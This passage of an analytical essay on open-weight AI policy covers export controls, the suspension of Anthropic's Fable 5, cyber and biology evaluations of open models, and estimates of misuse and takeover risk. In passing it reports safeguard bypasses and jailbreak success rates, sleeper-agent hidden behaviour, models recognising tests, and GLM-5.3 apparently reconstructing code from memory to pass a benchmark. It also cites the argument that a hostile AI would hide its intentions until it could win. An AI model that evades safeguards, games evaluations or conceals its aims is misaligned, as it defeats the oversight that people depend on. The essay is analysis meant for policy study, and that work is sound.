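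That July, Trump's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to support open models but left developers to decide whether to publish. The plan argued that open models help academic research and let start-ups avoid dependence on one supplier and organisations keep sensitive data to themselves. It also predicted that some open models would become global standards, which gave them "geostrategic value". In August Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote that policymakers in Washington had been debating a ban a year earlier (Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025)). He did not mention that the government's own report had recommended against restrictions at that time.

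Most of the plan's arguments come from the history of open-source software. That comparison probably helped defend the new policy, but it doesn't explain why the policy changed when it did, because NTIA had the same history available in 2024 and drew a more cautious conclusion. By the time of the plan, there was a new president, DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, and American officials were worried that the world would build on Chinese models.

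### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both off for everyone.

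Officials gave different reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details, and said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards.

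Lutnick's reason treats the model as a weapon that must not reach an enemy, while the unnamed official's is closer to coordinated disclosure. Lutnick's reason would justify keeping the controls indefinitely, since foreign intelligence services will always be there, but the official's would justify them only until repairs are finished. The government's next steps fit the official's reason somewhat better. On 26 June Lutnick let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with Anthropic, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. The controls may also have been a means of bargaining, since Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share information about misuse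 and provide computing power for government research.

The specific bypass probably did not justify the order. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic wanted its product back, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. The test does not show whether a better bypass might have unlocked abilities that only Mythos had.

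In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had similar abilities, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard. NTIA had recommended two years earlier that the government track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, so officials should have had an answer ready.

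The legal reasoning stretched old categories. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology does include the word "models", but that word dates from at least 1996 and referred to something else. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

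The controls also had side effects. Anthropic added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials.

This restriction worked quickly, which makes it a counterexample for people who cite the encryption controls to show that restricting software is futile. Anthropic could switch off Fable because users had never held a copy. If the company had published the weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter arrived. The strictest American control on an AI model so far therefore applied to models whose developer could already refuse requests and close accounts.

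### Chinese models and Huawei's equipment

A sixth comparison, to Huawei's mobile-network equipment, has become important in Congress. The Chinese company sold this equipment around the world, often with cheap loans from the Chinese state. American officials feared that China could use it for spying or shut it down in a war. The United States eventually paid rural telephone companies to remove it, in a programme known as "rip and replace". Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion, approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years.

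Seven senators invoked that programme when they urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise Chinese AI models. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the administration reportedly considered restricting trade with Moonshot and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Technology companies, meanwhile, signed their letter opposing broad restrictions.

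Whether the comparison holds depends on which danger from Huawei people have in mind. A network supplier needs continuing access to its equipment to maintain and update it, and that access might let it spy or cut off service. If people run a downloaded model on their own computers, with no connection to the developer, the developer has no such access. By Bartha's test, the comparison lacks a critical feature in that case. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour, as the experiments with sleeper agents showed, but inspecting and testing the model addresses that risk more directly than treating it like network equipment. Sharma also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which China used a backdoor in Huawei's equipment for espionage.

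Sharma thinks the comparison works much better for dependence. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese supplier, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national telephone network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split the work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some of it. Chinese companies now offer AI models free and sell the cloud services and chips that go with them. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure.

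So far, however, a model is far easier to replace than a telephone network. Sharma says adapting a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models. She accepts that the dependence is still shallow. The Huawei comparison is therefore more useful as a warning to monitor how hard it is to switch than as evidence that countries are already trapped.

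Of these decisions, the Pentagon's removal order is the most likely example of a comparison shaping policy. Congress chose a measure similar to the one it had used against Huawei, including the removal of products already in use, and some members cited Huawei. Khong argued in roughly the same way that the Korean analogy had influenced policy. But Congress can control what the government buys more easily than what private citizens download, so it might have chosen the same measure without thinking of Huawei. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

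### China considers closing the tap

China's government has also been weighing whether to restrict access to AI models. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as strict as a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank. Nine days after Reuters revealed the talks, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, which many people took as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called in that speech for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese law on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis.

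On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps and APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse.

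China's draft and the withdrawn American rule both exempt published weights, but they treat new releases differently. Under the American rule, a developer could escape the controls by publishing. The Chinese exemption covers models that are already published, and a developer would apparently still need permission, through a simpler procedure, before publishing a new one that used a listed technology. Unlike Lutnick's letter, which restricted access to a hosted model, the draft would leave hosted access alone and control the publication of weights, which nobody can reverse. This approach better fits how weights spread.

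None of the five comparisons is prominent in China's public explanation for controlling AI models. Chinese officials, like American ones, put models on a list of controlled technologies. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* describes earlier proposals that put model weights alongside chip designs. Misuse may not have been the main motive. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of models, though it isn't doing so now.

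That possibility matters most to people outside China and the United States. The Straits Times expects that a cut-off would hurt the start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models more than it would hurt the Chinese industry. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* presents the draft as a possible shift in China's long support for open models and considers what it means for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, but it cannot download newer models if they are not published. This supports Sharma's version of the Huawei comparison, in which the supplier's power comes from controlling access to the next product.

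### Where export law can reach

American and Chinese officials both chose export controls, so it matters what such controls can do about open weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the lawyer Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The decisions since 2025 show where some of those chokepoints might be.

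| Point of control | Can export law reach it? |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, though smugglers get some through |
| Weights that only the developer holds | Yes; the 2025 rule would have required licences for some transfers |
| Use of a closed model over the internet | Disputed; the Commerce Department claimed this power in June 2026 |
| The first publication of weights | The 2025 American rule exempted it; China's draft would apparently cover some releases |
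| Copies that people have downloaded | Not in practice |

A government could write a rule for the first publication of weights, but in the United States the developer might challenge it as a limit on speech. Export law is also poorly suited to controlling Chinese models entering the United States, because it mainly covers what leaves the country. The 2025 rule would have covered some weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology, but a foreign company could have avoided it by publishing them. The American government's remaining options for foreign models are to regulate chips, its own purchases and the companies that host the models.

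### How much the comparisons mattered

Khong could read secret memos from 1965, but the public evidence about these AI decisions is mostly official reports, a few letters and remarks to journalists. That makes it much harder to tell whether a comparison persuaded officials or only helped them explain their decisions. Most of the decisions also have a simpler explanation, such as rivalry with China or a change of president.

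The best evidence of harm from these comparisons is the June 2026 order, which relied on a legal category that didn't match the problem. Export law depends on whether a user is foreign, but the reported problem was that a user of any nationality could get past Fable's safeguards. Even perfect passport checks would have left American criminals free to try, and they would have shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have helped fix the problem. Officials had no law written for dangerous AI models, so they used export law. People often reason by analogy for this reason, and the result often fits poorly. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and fair procedures.

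The benefits are harder to find. GPT-2's staged release had few drawbacks and gave researchers time to study the model, but no one has shown that it prevented any harm. The order against Fable may have given the government time to strengthen its defences, though officials have not shown publicly what they did with those nineteen days. NTIA's decision to wait did no obvious damage and relied less on comparisons than the other decisions did.

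None of these American measures stopped a developer from publishing a model's weights. Some applied to closed models or to the government's own computers, and officials withdrew the others before they took effect. We therefore can't tell from these measures whether a ban on open release would fail, as the encryption controls did, or hold for decades, as the controls on uranium have. If China adopts its draft and refuses a licence to a company such as Moonshot, that will be a much better test.

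## Can the risk of a release be measured directly instead?

NTIA recommended waiting in 2024 because it had too little evidence of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. A few months earlier, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out a six-step method for gathering that evidence. Some of the 25 authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open models, so they had an interest in the answer. The method can still produce results they wouldn't welcome, as it did in one of the paper's two worked examples.

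### Six steps

Someone assessing a possible misuse of open models should:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources
2. estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models
3. describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm or get past those defences
5. judge how easily defenders could adapt
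6. state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images faked without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but once somebody had fine-tuned an open image model to depict a particular person, people with no skill could make them too, and there were already real victims. Stopping the spread of image models wasn't feasible because many run on a phone or laptop. It made more sense to act against models fine-tuned for this purpose and websites that distribute the images.

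The paper found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools, defenders could use AI too, and its authors knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. This finding hasn't lasted. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. By August 2026, an open model could build working attacks by itself. Because the paper stated its assumptions, readers can at least see which ones to recheck.

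They also graded seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the 2023 hackathon on the 1918 flu virus. Researchers who skip different steps can seem to disagree when they don't, as when one shows that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses and another shows that the same information is on the internet. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools.

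Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework can't be used to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Does tolerating a small harm mean accepting a large one?

People often make a cruder version of the marginal risk argument. They say that universities already teach virology, some of which could help a terrorist, so anyone who accepts those courses must also accept an open model that teaches the same things. One objection, from an online forum post, is that this follows only if the benefits and harms both grow in proportion to the number of people taught.

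Suppose that each person who learns a subject does 2 units of good, but has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs 100 units and wipes out everybody's good work. If *n* people learn it, the expected value is:

2*n* × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> − 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>)

| People taught | Chance of no disaster | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 |
| 50 | 61% | 21 |
| 200 | 13% | −33 |
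| 1,000 | 0.004% | −99.9 |

Teaching 50 people is better than teaching one, but teaching 1,000 will almost certainly end in disaster. It is therefore consistent to support virology courses but oppose a model that teaches everyone. Courses also take years, and teachers may notice a student who seems dangerous, whereas a model can teach anyone in private.

The result holds only if one disaster destroys everything. A pandemic might come close to that, but a thousand email fraudsters do roughly a thousand times as much damage as one, without cancelling the good that other people do with AI. The objection is therefore much stronger for biology than for ordinary crime. Harm could also fall as more people gain access, which Mark Zuckerberg expects to happen with AI and hacking.

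The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also warns about the cumulative risk of many small releases. If each of ten releases made attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it, they would end up about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year would show the total increase.

### How far behind are open models?

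Closed models' lead over open ones is easier to measure than harm. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the lead was four to seven months, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the method. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded beginner could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February.

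AISI also built a simulated company network of about 20 computers and had the models attempt a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. In AISI's tests of open models from most of 2025, the open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

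These networks had no active defenders, so success in them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which means the true gap may be slightly smaller than measured.

Other tests give different results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from February in hacking, but to one from December overall. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is six to seven months behind. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, according to CAISI, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide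 margin*.

The gap can disappear on a particular task. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting flaws. So an official estimating how much time defenders have must first decide which ability to defend against.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

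Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced in April and given only to trusted defenders. They had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. On this test, then, an open model had caught up in about four months.

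Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on the Claude models that had safeguards. This result matters for people who use GLM-5.3 through somebody else's service, but less for a decision about releasing weights, because attackers with the weights can train the safeguards away.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments think open ones are dangerous. But others also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3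 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026).

Irregular also found a problem that affects many such measurements. It inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly reconstructed the original code from memory and could compare it with the altered version. When an attacker uses a model to look for unknown flaws, the model has no corrected version to remember, so a high score on this kind of test may overstate the danger.

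None of these tests measures actual harm. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, replying to Anthropic on 6 October, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But a month is a short time, victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

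### Testing the most dangerous version

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it fine-tuned them as a determined attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version on biology tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web, and trained another on hacking contests in which the player breaks into a practice system. This is close to the test that American law on gun kits suggests, since the result depends on what someone can turn the model into.

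OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could raise the larger model to the level that OpenAI calls High, at which its own policy requires stronger protections, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI concluded that the answer to both was no. The altered versions of the model did worse than o3, a closed model that was itself below High, and on most of the biology tests at least one other open model already scored about as well.

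The release added little partly because other developers had already released similarly capable models, which makes the second answer less reassuring than it sounds. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did comparably well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

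OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It used the methods of 2025, but people will still have the weights when better methods exist. Tse and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should trigger a new evaluation. If a new evaluation of an open model gave a bad result, the model could not be recalled, but the result could still warn defenders. Tse and colleagues also say that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes any evaluation before release harder to trust.

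### Do models help beginners with biology?

By December 2025, AI models were outperforming biologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A model that answers questions well may still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some beginners to use a model and others to use only the internet.

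*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with the internet alone. The beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment in which 153 beginners attempted tasks like those in virus research in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people who had access to language models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who did not. People with access did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate was that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models hindered people, to 2.62.

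So few people finished that the laboratory trial could easily have missed an important effect. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to detect the increase four times out of five. The participants also used models from the summer of 2025, which are much weaker than today's.

Earlier trials mostly judged written work. Two studies from 2024, which Kapoor and colleagues cite, found that models gave no significant advantage in getting information. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that people using it wrote plans that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Models have clearly become more helpful with written work. It is still uncertain whether they help as much with laboratory work, which is where most attempts fail, as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's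 history of weapons programmes suggests.

### How much danger can a developer filter out?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, much as the developers of ESM3 and Evo left out viruses. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering removed about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point improvement.

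Hacking skill is hard to remove from a model because it relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, which customers want. Virology is easier to separate. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models without text on dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtering held up against fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such text, and it did little harm to the models' other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering protects less well against a user who can search for documents.

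### An estimate in deaths and dollars

To compare the harm of a release with its benefits, someone has to convert test results into an amount of harm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, attempted this in 2025 for open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He compared a world with such models to one in which only closed models with good safeguards had the same ability. The core of the estimate is:

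expected deaths per year = added chance of a pandemic per year × deaths in that pandemic

Greenblatt used a pandemic death toll of 30 million, his figure for Covid-19, and an added annual chance of somewhat more than 0.1 per cent. Exactly 0.1 per cent would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. His overall estimate is about 100,000, which requires an added chance of about 0.33 per cent or some possibility of a much deadlier pandemic.

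He then valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, allowing for wider economic damage:

100,000 deaths × $1 million = $100 billion a year

100,000 deaths × $10 million = $1 trillion a year

That is roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights of such a model, instead of only selling access to it, would enrich the world by that much. The table shows how the result changes with the added chance, with everything else held constant.

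| Added chance of a pandemic per year | Expected deaths per year | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3,000 | $3 billion to $30 billion |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | $30 billion to $300 billion |
| 0.33% | 100,000 | $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 1% | 300,000 | $300 billion to $3 trillion |

The answer therefore depends mainly on the added chance, which no experiment has measured. Greenblatt says this chance depends heavily on how many people with at least slight competence would attempt bioterrorism. A laboratory trial can show whether a model helps those people, but not how many there are.

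Greenblatt still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, though he wouldn't campaign for it. He expects open weights to help outside researchers make AI safer and to make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might reduce the risk of AI taking control from humanity, which he puts at about 30 per cent. He expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people on average, or about 1.7 billion out of 8.3 billion. A release that reduced those expected deaths by one part in 17,000 would offset a year of additional pandemic deaths.

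Someone who thinks the danger of takeover is a thousand times smaller would need the release to reduce it by 6 per cent, which is much harder to believe. The benefit to research is also uncertain. One reader replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had hardly used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit without releasing their most capable models.

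### What if a rival publishes anyway?

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year compares publishing such a model with a world in which nobody does. If a rival would publish an equivalent six months later, releasing first only brings the danger forward by half a year, which at the same rate means 50,000 expected deaths in total. Hedlin similarly argues that if America abandoned open models, other countries would use Chinese ones. But if every developer justifies its release on the grounds that another would publish anyway, together they will cause all the harm that each expected from the others.

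*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes the problem mathematically. When a developer withholds an AI model, people look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or another company's release. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If the model is equally useful to everyone, this is also the share of the model's capability that an immediate release would have added for the group by then. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates.

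| Group | Average time to find a substitute | Share added by release, after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers, such as foreign states | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
| Opportunistic criminals | Very long | Almost 100% |

On these figures, withholding a model hinders a hospital's security staff more than a foreign intelligence agency. It hinders opportunists most, so the case for withholding depends on how much harm they would do.

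Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access before publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with few safeguards. Early access is narrowly the best with the illustrative figures. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access in 31.3 per cent, staying closed in 18.3 per cent and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8 per cent.

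These percentages depend on the input values Commey allowed, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Staying closed came out best in 7.7 per cent of cases when the inputs varied over narrow ranges and 32.3 per cent when they varied over wide ones. Within the main set, it came out best in 2.5 per cent of cases in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Commey's model also takes the cost of a catastrophe as an input, so anyone using it still needs a figure like Greenblatt's.

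### Should governments wait for a first disaster?

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests a plan that needs fewer numbers, which is to leave open models alone until one causes a limited disaster. He expects governments to ban them soon afterwards, arguing that people resent paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one has happened. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers whose first warning would come too late, such as an AI takeover, since a hostile AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't include hacking, because criminals would do billions of dollars of damage and governments would respond before the internet collapsed.

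Alexander thinks bioterrorism would probably give a warning too. Most bioterrorists fail to kill anyone, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack with AI help might kill one or two people and alarm everybody. He admits that the strongest counterargument is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no attempted attack between those two stages.

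Invented figures can illustrate how much this matters. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attempts happen at random, once every five years on average, and effectiveness doubles every six months, there is a 41 per cent chance that no attempt occurs during those doublings. If it doubles every two months, the chance is 74 per cent. Alexander replies that AI would probably also make attempts more common. With an average of one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to 1 per cent for six-month doublings and 22 per cent for two-month doublings.

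Even then, an attempt is a useful warning only if investigators discover that an open model helped. A ban would also leave every published model in circulation, so the plan works only if none of the models released before the first disaster could help cause a much larger one. For this reason, Özcan and colleagues think that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The case for waiting is much stronger for hacking than for biology, because hacking attacks are frequent and people can repair the damage.

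### The numbers that come from past cases

Greenblatt, Commey and Alexander all need numbers that nobody can get by testing a model, so they have to take them from history or guess. Greenblatt uses the death toll of Covid-19, which was not a planned terrorist attack. The frequency of attempts is harder to estimate. No terrorist is known to have started a pandemic in the past 50 years. The probability of seeing none in that time would be 95 per cent if the yearly chance of such a pandemic were 0.1 per cent, and still 61 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The historical record is therefore not enough to distinguish reliably between these two yearly figures, and Greenblatt's estimate of deaths would be ten times higher with the second.

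Alexander's prediction about politics is based on the reactions to the attacks of 11 September 2001, to Covid-19 and to the break-in at Hugging Face. But some proposed controls have failed even after a disaster. Senator Judd Gregg called for encryption controls after the 2001 attacks and found no support. The US Senate rejected wider background checks on gun buyers after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Both encryption and guns had organised defenders before the disaster, and Microsoft, Nvidia and more than a hundred other companies now defend open models. A government might therefore do less after a first disaster than Alexander expects.

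Commey compares AI with the cheap drones that helped Ukraine fight a larger army until both sides had them. The comparison is used only to discuss how access spreads, because drones need factories and operators, while anyone can copy a model's weights. The results depend more on how fast defenders act. Commey assumes that selected defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. Estimates based on past software flaws vary widely. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix flaws that Project Zero reported, while vulnerable copies of Log4j may remain in use for a decade or more. Under Commey's assumption, defenders who get a model a year before the public have a 70 per cent chance of finishing before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average, the chance is 26 per cent.
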